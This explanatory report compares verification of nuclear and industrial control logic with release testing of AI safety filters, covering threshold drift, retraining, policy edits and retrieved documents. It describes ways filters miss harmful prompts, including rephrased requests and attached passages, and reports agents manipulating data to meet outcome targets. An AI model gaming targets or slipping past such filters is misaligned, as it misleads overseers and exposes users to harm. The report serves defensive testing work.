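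Suppose a small controller opens a relief valve. It has six on/off inputs, a latch, and a timer that counts tenths of a second up to a minute. The six inputs have 64 combinations, the latch has two states and the timer has 600, which makes 76,800 cases. The timer also slows each test, because the tester has to wait an average of 30 seconds for it to reach the right count.

| Controller | Cases | Time to test them all |
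|---|---|---|
| Six on/off inputs | 64 | About a minute, at one test a second |
| With a latch | 128 | About two minutes |
| With a latch and a timer | 76,800 | 27 days |
| With one analog input of 4,096 levels as well | 315 million | 300 years |
| With two such analog inputs | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 million years |

These figures assume that the tester knows every internal state. If the program contains an undocumented counter, two tests that look identical can give different results. Testing every sequence of inputs would avoid this assumption, but sequences can be any length, so the tester would never finish without evidence from the design of how many past inputs can affect the controller's output.

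The NRC accepts that only a few relatively simple digital system designs can be fully tested. According to *Realization of a Automated T-way Combinatorial Testing Approach*, a study of an embedded digital device, full testing "has never proven to be practical" as a way to qualify equipment.

Designers who want to meet the criterion therefore have to keep the safety function small. They can put the setpoint comparison and the vote in one simple device and the displays, records and self-tests in another. At Turkey Point, by contrast, the self-test shared a controller with the emergency logic. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, has gone further and sought a backup that uses no software, according to NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001*, which summarizes the views of ten experts on safety-critical software.

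Regression testing is also much easier for a device this small. Engineers can repeat every test case after a modification, so they don't need an impact analysis to choose which ones to run. A device can still pass a complete test if its requirements are wrong.

Most digital protection systems are too large to test exhaustively. *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance* (Betancourt, Birla and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by the NRC and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, uses the term "complex logic" for software or programmed hardware that verification alone cannot practicably show to be correct in all its behavior. This definition can include a large chip design that runs no software, and may exclude a very small program.

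A relay can fail in only a few ways, so engineers can list each one and trace its effects. Complex logic could contain an enormous number of different faults but usually has very few, and Betancourt and colleagues compare looking for them this way to searching for a needle in a haystack. The experts NRC consulted recommended combining several kinds of evidence for complex systems, because no single approach gives adequate assurance.

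### How model checking works

A model checker is a program that explores every state that a model of the logic can reach and looks for a violation of a written requirement. Consider the gas turbine whose programmer misplaced a start-up inhibit, so that it blocked the overspeed trip as well as the temperature trip. An engineer could check the logic like this:

1. Build a model of the logic, including its memory and timers.
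2. Write the requirement as a formal property. Here it could be G (too fast → trip), where G means "at every step" and the arrow means "implies".
3. Run the model checker. In the simplest method, it begins with the states in which the controller can start up, adds every state that any inputs could lead to in one processing cycle, and repeats this until it finds no new states.
4. Examine the result. For the turbine, the tool would return a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that violates the property. The turbine starts, spins too fast, and does not trip.
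5. Decide whether the counterexample reveals a design error, a mistake in the model or property, or a situation that cannot occur in the plant.

A test set with full MC/DC coverage missed this fault because no test combined overspeed with a start. With model checking, the engineer only has to write down that the overspeed trip must always work, without having to think of that combination.

Properties can also describe things that must never happen, such as a pump receiving commands to start and stop at the same time. *Model checking I&C logics* (2023) explains that these requirements are very hard to verify by testing. A test can show that the pump received no contradictory commands on one occasion, but it can't show that the pump will never receive them.

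Exploring states one at a time would soon become too slow. Symbolic model checkers instead use compact formulas to represent large sets of states (Pakonen, 2021, *Model-checking I&C logics*). Bounded model checking examines only sequences up to a chosen length. It is faster but gives a weaker guarantee, because a longer sequence might still violate the property.

### What model checking found in Finnish plants

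VTT, a Finnish research centre, has used model checking on nuclear control logic for the regulator STUK and plant owners since 2008. By 2020 it had found 66 confirmed design issues at three sites: the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the Loviisa plant during the replacement of its control systems, and the then planned Hanhikivi 1 plant. *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021) reports that most of the designs had already gone through testing or other conventional checks. The table lists the features that made the issues hard to find, and some issues had more than one.

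| Feature | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment could act when it was not needed | 22 | 33% |
| Events had to coincide to within milliseconds | 21 | 32% |
| Operators or maintenance staff did something unwise or badly timed | 19 | 29% |
| The plant's readings were unlikely or even impossible | 14 | 21% |
| The logic mishandled information about whether signals were valid | 6 | 9% |
| An output froze permanently | 5 | 8% |

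Memory elements and delays each appeared in 65% of the faulty designs, and both make exhaustive testing impractical. Eight of the issues arose from interactions between systems, so testing each system separately could not have revealed them.

In one design, a safety function was supposed to act for a minute when a certain condition appeared. If the condition flickered on and off and then returned exactly one minute later, the function did not respond. The model checker found this fault in 0.04 seconds. The designers had used the same pattern in several functions.

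Another design let operators take a redundant channel out of service with a switch, which also sent a signal to prevent them from switching off the other channels. The signal took one processing cycle to arrive, so operators who turned several switches in the same cycle could disable all of those channels. Operators were not supposed to do this, and a tester would have had trouble turning the switches at exactly the same moment. The model contained 118 function blocks, and checking it took 1.9 seconds.

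Model checking can also handle far more states than testing can. *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) describes a device at Olkiluoto 3 that decides which commands to pumps and valves take priority. It has about 40 inputs and outputs, and its model has about 10²⁰ states. Visiting each state once would take over a billion years at the 2,580 tests a second that Lee and colleagues achieved with their emulator. The model checker took seconds to check each property.

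Model checking usually takes days per system rather than weeks if engineers have suitable tools and well-defined requirements. It should take less time after a modification, because they can update the existing model and recheck all the old properties. Rechecking them works like a regression test that covers every state of the model.

VTT and its clients wrote these accounts, so they are not neutral about whether the method is worth its cost. But engineers did change the designs of the reactor trip and power control systems at Loviisa in response to the issues. STUK also considers the method very effective at finding defects that would be impractical to find on test equipment or a plant simulator.

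The number of issues is less informative about safety. VTT judged that their possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function, and some of the scenarios were extremely unlikely. The papers also do not report how many faults model checking missed, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from the 66 issues.

VTT has continued to find problems. Pakonen's thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts the total at more than one hundred, including those from railway projects. *Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* describes similar work on the two older Olkiluoto reactors, where VTT checked the early functional diagrams before the supplier's detailed logic. VTT found contradictory commands, frozen logic and equipment that could start needlessly.

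### What a proof about a model leaves out

The model may be wrong. Suppliers don't give VTT the source code for their basic function blocks, so its analysts model the blocks from written descriptions. If a description is slightly wrong about a timer's behavior, the tool could report a fault that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

VTT's models also usually omit the plant, so the inputs can change in ways that real pressures and temperatures cannot. In one case, a function should have started when a measurement fell below 10, but it did not respond if the measurement fell from above 10 to below 8 within one processing cycle. Pakonen describes such a drop as physically very unlikely. Leaving out the plant produces false alarms but is otherwise cautious, because a requirement that holds for every possible input also holds for the realistic ones.

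Missing properties are harder to notice. A model checker given only the turbine's temperature requirement would pass the logic without checking the overspeed trip. Betancourt and colleagues mention a small, critical module that Korean researchers had tested and formally verified. A separate analysis, which worked back from possible failures to their causes, then found a defect that the earlier checks had missed.

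Fortum, which owns Loviisa, considers poorly defined requirements the biggest practical difficulty. When a plant replaces old equipment, the original requirements may survive only as logic diagrams. Even good requirements for analog equipment don't cover questions that arise with digital systems, such as what an output should be when the power comes on. Written requirements can also be wrong, as they were in two of the first 40 issues VTT found.

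A proof about a design also does not cover the compiler that turns it into code or the processor that runs the code. NRC cites Intel's 1994 division fault, in which a mistake in a script corrupted a table that the processor used for division, so even a correct program could calculate the wrong answer. VTT has added single hardware failures to its models with almost no increase in computing time. These models can show whether the logic tolerates a broken part, but not whether the processor's design is correct. Engineers therefore still need to test the finished equipment.

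Sometimes the model is too large to check completely, a problem known as state explosion. Each additional on/off memory element can double the number of states. When VTT and its partners modelled communication delays between parts of a control system, bounded model checking was the only practical option. Pakonen's thesis describes newer methods that verify parts of a system separately or handle analog values without dividing them into steps. These methods have revealed issues in logic that engineers had thought too complex to check.

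### Proving that two versions agree

Regression verification means proving that a new version behaves like the old one except where engineers intended a change. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed it for ordinary programs in the late 2000s. Their method compares matching functions in the two versions. Once it proves that a pair gives the same results, it can treat calls to either function as interchangeable when checking the functions that call them. Chip designers use a similar technique, equivalence checking, to show that two circuits compute the same thing.

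The old version serves as the oracle, so engineers don't have to write a complete set of requirements. That is useful if the requirements survive only as diagrams. Leaving aside the new temperature setting, the turbine's old program trips whenever the turbine is hot or too fast, and the faulty one does the same except during a start. They differ in three of the eight combinations of conditions:

| Hot | Too fast | Starting | Old version | New version | Did the engineers intend this? |
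|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Trips | Keeps running | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Trips | Keeps running | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Trips | Keeps running | No |

The engineers specify that the versions may differ only when the turbine is hot, starting and not spinning too fast. The proof fails, and the tool returns one of the two unintended differences. The engineers don't have to suspect a problem with the overspeed trip or write a requirement for it.

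But the result depends on how carefully they define the exception. If they allowed the versions to differ whenever the turbine is starting, the proof would succeed even though the fault remained. Someone independent should therefore check the exception as closely as the code.

Controllers with memory are harder to compare because the two versions must give matching outputs in every cycle for as long as they run. In *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software*, Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues (2015) translate both programs into a model checker's language and use a coupling invariant, a relationship between the two programs' memories that always holds.

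For example, suppose the old version of a 40-second timer counts up from 0 and the new one counts down from 40. The invariant is that the two counts add up to 40. This is true when the timers start, and it stays true because each second one count rises by one and the other falls by one. The old timer therefore reaches 40 exactly when the new one reaches 0. The proof covers any number of runs, whereas testing can cover only a limited number.

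Beckert and colleagues successfully tried the method on the Pick-and-Place Unit, a benchmark for factory automation. In *Proving equivalence between control software variants for Programmable Logic Controllers* (2015), Ulewicz, Vogel-Heuser and colleagues applied it to programs with several variants, so that companies can get rid of those they don't need. In *A Verification-Supported Evolution Approach to Assist Software Application Engineers*, Ulewicz, Ulbrich and colleagues added two notations for describing what a change is meant to do and tested their approach on a laboratory plant. These studies show that regression verification can work on controller programs, but the evidence that it works on full-size protection systems is weaker than the evidence for model checking from VTT's industrial projects.

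A successful proof could also preserve some of the reliability evidence from before a change. *On the Preservation of the Trust by Regression Verification of PLC software* (Cha, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2019) presents regression verification as a way to maintain trust in software that changes repeatedly. If two versions respond identically to every demand outside the exception, the old version's record on those demands is relevant to the new one. An assessor could then justify much more confidence that the change did no harm.

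However, this comparison uses the old version as the oracle, so it cannot detect a fault that both versions share. In the Boeing 777's software, version -03 suppressed the effect of the accelerometer error and version -04 did not. Comparing their outputs might therefore have revealed the error, provided that the model included failed accelerometers and restarts. Comparing -04 with later versions that had the same error would not have revealed it.

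Like test selection based on source code, these proofs are also no help when engineers change only the compiler or processor.

Comparing each version only with the one before it is risky, because ten modifications, each with a small, reasonable exception, could together allow a large change in behavior. The experts the NRC consulted recommended analyzing changes against the original system as well as the latest version.

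### Running both versions on the same signals

Engineers can also compare the versions by running them side by side. The old version still controls the plant while the new one receives the same signals with its outputs disconnected, and a computer records any differences. Engineers can instead replay recorded signals to both versions. The experts NRC consulted listed running both versions in parallel for extended periods as a possible safeguard after a change.

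This tests some things a proof leaves out, including the compiled program, the new processor and electrical noise from real sensors. It is especially good at finding needless trips, because a plant spends nearly all its time in conditions where protection systems should do nothing.

A trial is much less effective at finding missed trips. If real demands occur at random about once a year, a six-month trial has a 61% chance of including none. Replaying recordings of past emergencies helps, but only with the kinds of emergency that have already happened and been recorded.

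Recordings are also less useful after the point where the two versions respond differently. If the new version would have closed a valve two seconds earlier than the old one did, the pressures recorded from then on reflect the later closure and cannot show whether the earlier one would have caused a problem.

Even two identical controllers may disagree briefly because they read their sensors at slightly different times. Engineers comparing them usually have to ignore very short differences to avoid constant false alarms. But if engineers ignore all differences shorter than half a second, they could miss a start signal that ends a few hundredths of a second too soon for a breaker to close.

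## What an update changes in an AI safety filter and what release tests measure

Developers of AI safety filters also run the old and new versions on the same inputs, usually a few hundred or a few thousand stored prompts. The differences they can find with those prompts depend on which part of the filter has changed.

### The parts of a filter

A filter works much like the low-level switch on the backup pump, but its input is usually text from a user's prompt, the model's answer or both. Some filters instead use the model's internal state, the thousands of numbers it computes as it processes the text. A classifier turns the input into a score, which should be higher for harmful items. The filter blocks items that score at or above the threshold and lets the rest pass.

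A written policy defines what the filter should block. In many filters, the policy affects behavior only through the training data, which people or other models labelled according to the policy. In others, a language model reads the policy alongside each item, so developers can change the filter's behavior by editing the policy.

| What changes | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Developers retrain it on a new kind of attack | Old and new kinds of harmful item, and harmless items |
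| Threshold | Developers lower it to catch more | False-positive rate and recall at the new value |
| Policy | Developers add an exception | Items on both sides of the exception, with updated labels |
| Base model | Developers replace the model whose internal state the filter reads | False-positive rate and recall at the old threshold |
| Context | The application starts attaching documents to prompts | The same items with and without documents |

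The classifier itself changes in only one of these cases. A team that tests its filter only after retraining would skip the other four.

### False-positive rate, recall and AUROC

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, and recall is the share of harmful items it blocks. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers but risky as a release test.

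Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow the same distribution shifted up by 2. To block 1% of harmless prompts, developers set the threshold at 2.326. An update then shifts all scores equally.

| Situation | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 37% | 0.921 |
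| All scores rise by 1.3 | 15% | 84% | 0.921 |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.921 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 and the threshold rises to 3.626 | 1% | 37% | 0.921 |

After the rise, a harmless prompt needs an old score of only 1.026 to reach the threshold, and about 15% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on which of two scores is higher, and adding 1.3 to both does not change that. The boiler controller had the same kind of problem when engineers fitted a pressure sensor with a different scale.

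### Replacing the model under a fixed filter

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in real models. They studied probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a model's internal state. Their procedure was:

1. Train a probe on 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, holding out a fifth to choose its settings.
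2. Set the threshold so that the probe blocks at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts.
3. Replace the model with a later version, leaving the probe and threshold exactly as they were.
4. Measure the false-positive rate, recall and AUROC on other prompts, before and after.

They did this for 16 updates of publicly available models and repeated two of them on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven. The table shows five of the 18.

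| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base version to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base versions | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat versions | 2.3 | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |
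| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average over 1,000 random splits of the prompts. Recall doubled at the same time, so a team that tested only harmful prompts would have thought the filter had improved. In the last row, the filter blocked far fewer harmless prompts but missed most of the harmful ones, so a team that tested only harmless prompts would also have thought it had improved.

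AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. Shire and Kim applied Duan's proposed criteria, which treat a probe as out of date if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of the 18 comparisons met either criterion. Measuring the similarity of the two models' internal states did not help much either. For the base versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, the similarity was at least 0.993 out of 1 in every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

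The count of ten out of 18 probably overstates the risk for a typical operator. Ten of the comparisons started from a base model, which its developers had not yet trained to hold conversations, and nine of those ten ended in over-blocking. The other eight went from one chat-trained version to another, which is the more likely update in service. Of those eight, one more than doubled the false-positive rate, one halved recall, and six stayed within the factor of two. The prompt format had also changed in the comparison where the false-positive rate more than doubled. Shire and Kim do not claim that any company has replaced a model under an unchanged probe, though they note that Google researchers' work on probes informed the ones deployed in Gemini.

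A strict threshold is also more fragile than a loose one. When the probes blocked 5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, only five comparisons ended in over-blocking.

The easiest good check is to keep the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, run them through the new model and count how many the filter now blocks. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 comparisons covering many layers of the models. It flagged about 94% of the comparisons in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared about 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the first group. A standard statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 97% of that group but cleared only 54% of the others, so a team relying on it would have investigated many harmless updates.

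Even this count covers only the kinds of prompts in the stored set. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 1.2 times its old value. But the filter blocked 2.2 times as many of the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set, which ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. An operator whose users often ask such questions would notice a change that the main test missed.

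### Resetting the threshold

Usually the scores had shifted or spread out, but harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones. Shire and Kim predicted the new false-positive rate using only the changes in the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores. In the second half of the study, which they had planned in advance, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons. Predictions using the average alone were that close in 73%. A wider spread can do as much harm as a shift. In the worked example, raising the standard deviation of harmless scores from 1 to 1.5 would increase the false-positive rate from 1% to 6%.

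Developers can restore the false-positive rate by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that blocks 1% of them. They need no new labels. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore recall. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the filter with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. On the second set of prompts, it caught 62.6%, down from 71.3%. Developers would need labelled harmful prompts to detect these drops, because resetting the threshold uses only harmless ones.

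Instead of stored prompts, a team could use live traffic, which is always up to date, and choose the new threshold so that the filter blocks the same share of all traffic as before. But if harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of the traffic, this method sets the threshold too high. When this happened in the study's simulation, recall fell to between 20% and 23% on the main set of prompts.

### Retraining on new threats

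Retraining changes the classifier itself, so it can change the order of the scores as well as their values. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining on a filter sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Each round added one threat the filter had been missing, such as harmful requests written in classical Chinese or coaching for gamblers. Developers trained every new version from the same starting model on all the examples collected by then.

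The release rule uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed harmful items and wrongly blocked harmless ones:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful items the filter blocks, FP the number of harmless items it blocks, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. A new version needs an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not be more than 5 points below the previous version's. Two of the six versions at first scored between 92 and 94 and needed extra training. The company also tracks six general benchmarks, but the rule does not include them.

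| Test set | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, from customers' traffic (added in v1) | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Classical Chinese, from a published attack | 74.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gambling (added in v4) | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
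| XSTest | 79.7 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

These results are good overall. On the sets drawn from customers' traffic, no earlier threat's score fell by as much as one point in any round. Scores on five of the six general benchmarks ended higher than they began, and the score on the sixth, OpenAI's, ended 0.2 points lower. The OpenAI score fell by 4 points in v4, the version that added gambling, and the release rule would have allowed a drop of any size on that benchmark.

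A small change in F1 can hide a larger change in the number of attacks the filter misses. The set based on a published attack contains 500 harmful items and no harmless ones, so its F1 depends only on recall. The scores imply that v0 missed 201 attacks and that the next five versions missed 57, 77, 26, 51 and 65. Between v3 and v4, the number of missed attacks nearly doubled, while F1 fell by only 2.7 points, well inside the tolerance. Every later version still missed far fewer attacks than v0, but an attacker who had failed against v3 might have succeeded against v4.

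F1 can also hide over-blocking. Before Sangfor trained it on role-play attacks, the filter blocked 67% of the harmless items in that test set and still scored 84, because it caught nearly all the harmful ones. The set has 1,260 harmful items and only 643 harmless ones, so a version that caught every harmful item could block 132 harmless ones, about 20%, and still reach the 95 that the rule requires. The released version blocked 1.7%. Separate limits on recall and the false-positive rate would be safer.

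The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an early threat could fall by nearly 25 points over five releases without breaking the rule. No rule can include a threat that nobody has identified yet. The extra training that raised v5's score on role-play attacks enough to pass also lowered its score on requests disguised as mathematics from 73.2 to 68.7. Sangfor added that threat in the next round.

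### When the tolerance is as small as the noise

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports how individual updates changed recall and over-blocking. Sandoval and Topcu left the filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, unchanged and added a layer of probes that estimates whether each verdict is wrong and reverses it if so. They then simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harmful content appeared in the traffic, and updated the probes each time.

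An update had to pass a test on 300 labelled items. Its recall could be at most 5 percentage points below the level before the new content appeared, and its rate of over-blocking at most 5 points above. Updates passed in 79 episodes. Compared with the probes they replaced, these updates had the following effects:

| Measure | Better | Unchanged | Worse | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44 | 27 | 8 | 4.1 points |
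| Blocking of harmless items | 12 | 42 | 25 | 0.9 points |

Most updates therefore helped or did no measurable harm. But an update can pass the test and still be worse than the version it replaces, because the test compares it with an older standard and allows a margin.

The test is also rather noisy. Only some of the 300 items were harmful, so the standard error of recall was between 3 and 7 points. The largest loss equals two extra misses among 49 harmful items, so it may have been due to chance. With a standard error of 5 points, an update whose true recall is 8 points below the standard would still have about a 27% chance of passing. In one episode, the existing model with updated probes failed the test on 300 items but passed it on 2,820.

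The labels are another source of error. A language model labelled items as harmful or harmless, and its labels differed from human labellers' on about 7% of this data set. Two versions can still be compared because the same labels apply to both, but the absolute figures are less certain.

Sandoval and Topcu also retrained Llama Guard 3 itself, running the same training five times from different random starting points. Average recall rose from 76% to 83%, but the share of harmless items blocked rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. On 1,290 other items, each retrained version had between 4 and 8 negative flips, which are items it got wrong that the original had got right. It also corrected between 3 and 8 of the original's mistakes, so the total number correct changed by no more than 4. A developer who compared only the totals would see little change, even though the filter would now block or allow different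 things for some users.

### Editing the policy

When a filter takes its written policy as input, a one-sentence edit can change thousands of verdicts. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must not give advice about doses. The pharmacy then adds an exception for doses printed on the packet, unless the patient is a child. The old tests ask about prescription doses for adults, so they would pass even if the filter applied neither the exception nor the limit for children. The pharmacy needs at least three new tests: a printed dose for an adult, a printed dose for a child, and a dose that the user wrongly claims is on the packet.

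*SafePyramid*, a benchmark by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), measures how well models handle rules like these. It contains 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and the model has to list every rule the conversation breaks. The simplest version has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can forbid something otherwise allowed. The hardest rewrites everything using invented concepts that the policy itself defines.

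| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, built to apply custom policies | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The figures are the share of conversations for which the model listed exactly the right rules. This is much harder than deciding whether to block, because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A filter could reach the right verdict with an imperfect list. The drop from the first column to the second is more relevant to updates, since developers often add exceptions and conditions to a policy that already works.

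Most models' errors on the second version came mainly from exceptions. Often a model noticed a phrase that resembled an exception and missed details showing that the exception did not apply. The pharmacy's third test checks for this mistake. Asking about one rule at a time, with the related rules supplied, raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's score on the second version from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply many of the rules but had trouble keeping track of the whole policy.

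In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) tested policy edits to Uber's filter for its customer-service agents. They kept the classifier fixed and changed only the lists of what each agent should and should not handle. With only a list of permitted requests, the filter wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly approved 4.7% of messages it should have blocked. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut wrong approvals to 2.0% but raised wrong blocks to 8.2%.

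A policy change can also make the labels out of date. Some of Uber's test messages combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the filter blocked 92% of them. The false-positive rate is 3.6% if the policy is to block such messages and 17.1% if it is to approve them, even though the filter's verdicts are the same. Developers therefore have to review the labels before they rerun old tests against a new policy.

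Uber's release process addresses several of these problems. A new policy must meet set limits on three groups of test items: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult boundary cases, and samples of real traffic. Developers keep the examples that prompted the edit out of the tests that judge it. The new policy then runs on live traffic without affecting users, and reviewers examine cases where it disagrees with the old one. Pal and colleagues do not count a disagreement as an error until someone has checked it, because the old policy may have been wrong. A limited release follows, and the team can restore the old policy if something goes wrong.

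Some filters add rules to their own policy. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns users' complaints into general written rules. A rule drawn from a few complaints can easily be too broad. For example, a rule that lets coworkers share information for routine coordination could wrongly let them share a client's insurance details. The system therefore writes narrower rules where similar cases have different correct answers, and it ignores a broad rule until enough evidence supports it. If a rule has been right in its only use, a cautious estimate of its reliability (the lower 5% point, starting from a uniform prior) is only 22%. After ten successes out of ten, the estimate is 76%.

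### Adding documents to the prompt

An application can change its filter's input without changing the filter. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents affect a filter's verdicts. The researchers gave five filters 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not make the questions less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

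On average, the filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions, with a range from 3% to 24%. About 72% of these changes were negative flips, in which a filter let through a question it had previously flagged correctly. When the filters judged models' answers instead of questions, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts. In a manual check of 150 of those changes, 64% were for the worse.

One passage caused much of the effect, and adding more made only a modest difference. Random passages unrelated to the question also changed verdicts. On harmless questions, the filters changed about 14% of their verdicts, but two-thirds of those changes corrected a mistake. Harmless text seems to push these filters toward a verdict of "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless questions but causes them to miss more harmful ones. A release test that used only harmless questions could therefore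 make the added documents look like an improvement.

She and her colleagues tried two simple remedies. Letting one of the models reason for longer reduced the changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five filters, a larger share of the remaining changes to question verdicts was for the worse.

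## How far the weakness of partial testing carries over to AI safety filters

The case for treating a filter update like a change to protection logic rests on three claims. Release tests sample a tiny part of the possible inputs, an overall score can rise while results for one kind of input get worse, and an unchanged part can fail when its surroundings change. All three are largely true of AI filters. But filters differ from pumps and relays in ways that make some of the usual remedies useless and others much easier to apply.

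### What carries over

A 20-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

The number of possible prompts would matter less if similar prompts always got similar verdicts, because each test would then provide evidence about prompts like it. Classifiers often behave this way, but the exceptions are hard to predict. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave AI agents two nearly identical jobs. In both, the agent had to check whether experimental results met a statistical threshold and then write a report. Agents preparing a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, often by manipulating the data, compared with 4.5% for agents preparing a grant renewal. This study tested the agents'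 own conduct rather than a filter, but She and colleagues found that harmless passages could change filters' verdicts too.

There is good evidence that averages hide local weaknesses. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined how 21 openly available models responded to harmful and harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one test set, but 16.3% of those that referred to Jewish people. Airavata, an Indian model, complied with 9% of the hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the study.

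Replacing the model under a fixed filter can also cause trouble, as Shire and Kim showed. Companies that rent a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. An unchanged application that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

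### One total and twenty categories

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 20 categories of harmful prompt, with 50 prompts in each. One category is requests for help with stalking. The developer retrains the filter and gets these results:

| Prompts | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking (50) | 48 (96%) | 30 (60%) |
| The other 19 categories (950) | 902 (94.9%) | 925 (97.4%) |
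| Total (1,000) | 950 (95%) | 955 (95.5%) |

A release rule based on the total would approve the update, though the filter now misses 20 stalking requests instead of two. At least 18 of these misses are negative flips.

If the test set matched real traffic and every category were equally serious, the update would still be a small improvement. But the traffic may change in response to the update. If stalking requests grew to half of all harmful prompts, the new version would block 78.7% of the total, compared with 95.5% for the old one. People can also rephrase a blocked request. If attempts succeed independently, someone who tries three times has a 78% chance of getting a stalking request past the new filter, up from about 12% with the old one.

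### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers found the fault in Turkey Point's sequencers by reading the logic diagrams, but a neural classifier has no such diagrams. It may have billions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a condition such as "maintenance switch off", so developers can't measure its MC/DC coverage. They also can't find a missing exception by reading the weights.

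Impact analysis is also much less useful for AI safety filters. Retraining can change every weight, and every prompt passes through the changed weights, so a safe selection method would choose all the old tests. Filter developers therefore have an easier choice than control engineers. They should rerun all the old tests, though they still have to work out which new ones they need.

Some filters give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next, particularly those that use a language model to write out a judgment. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their 25 prompts three to five times, and some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. A filter that misses a prompt once in 20 runs on average will pass a single test of that prompt 95% of the time. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

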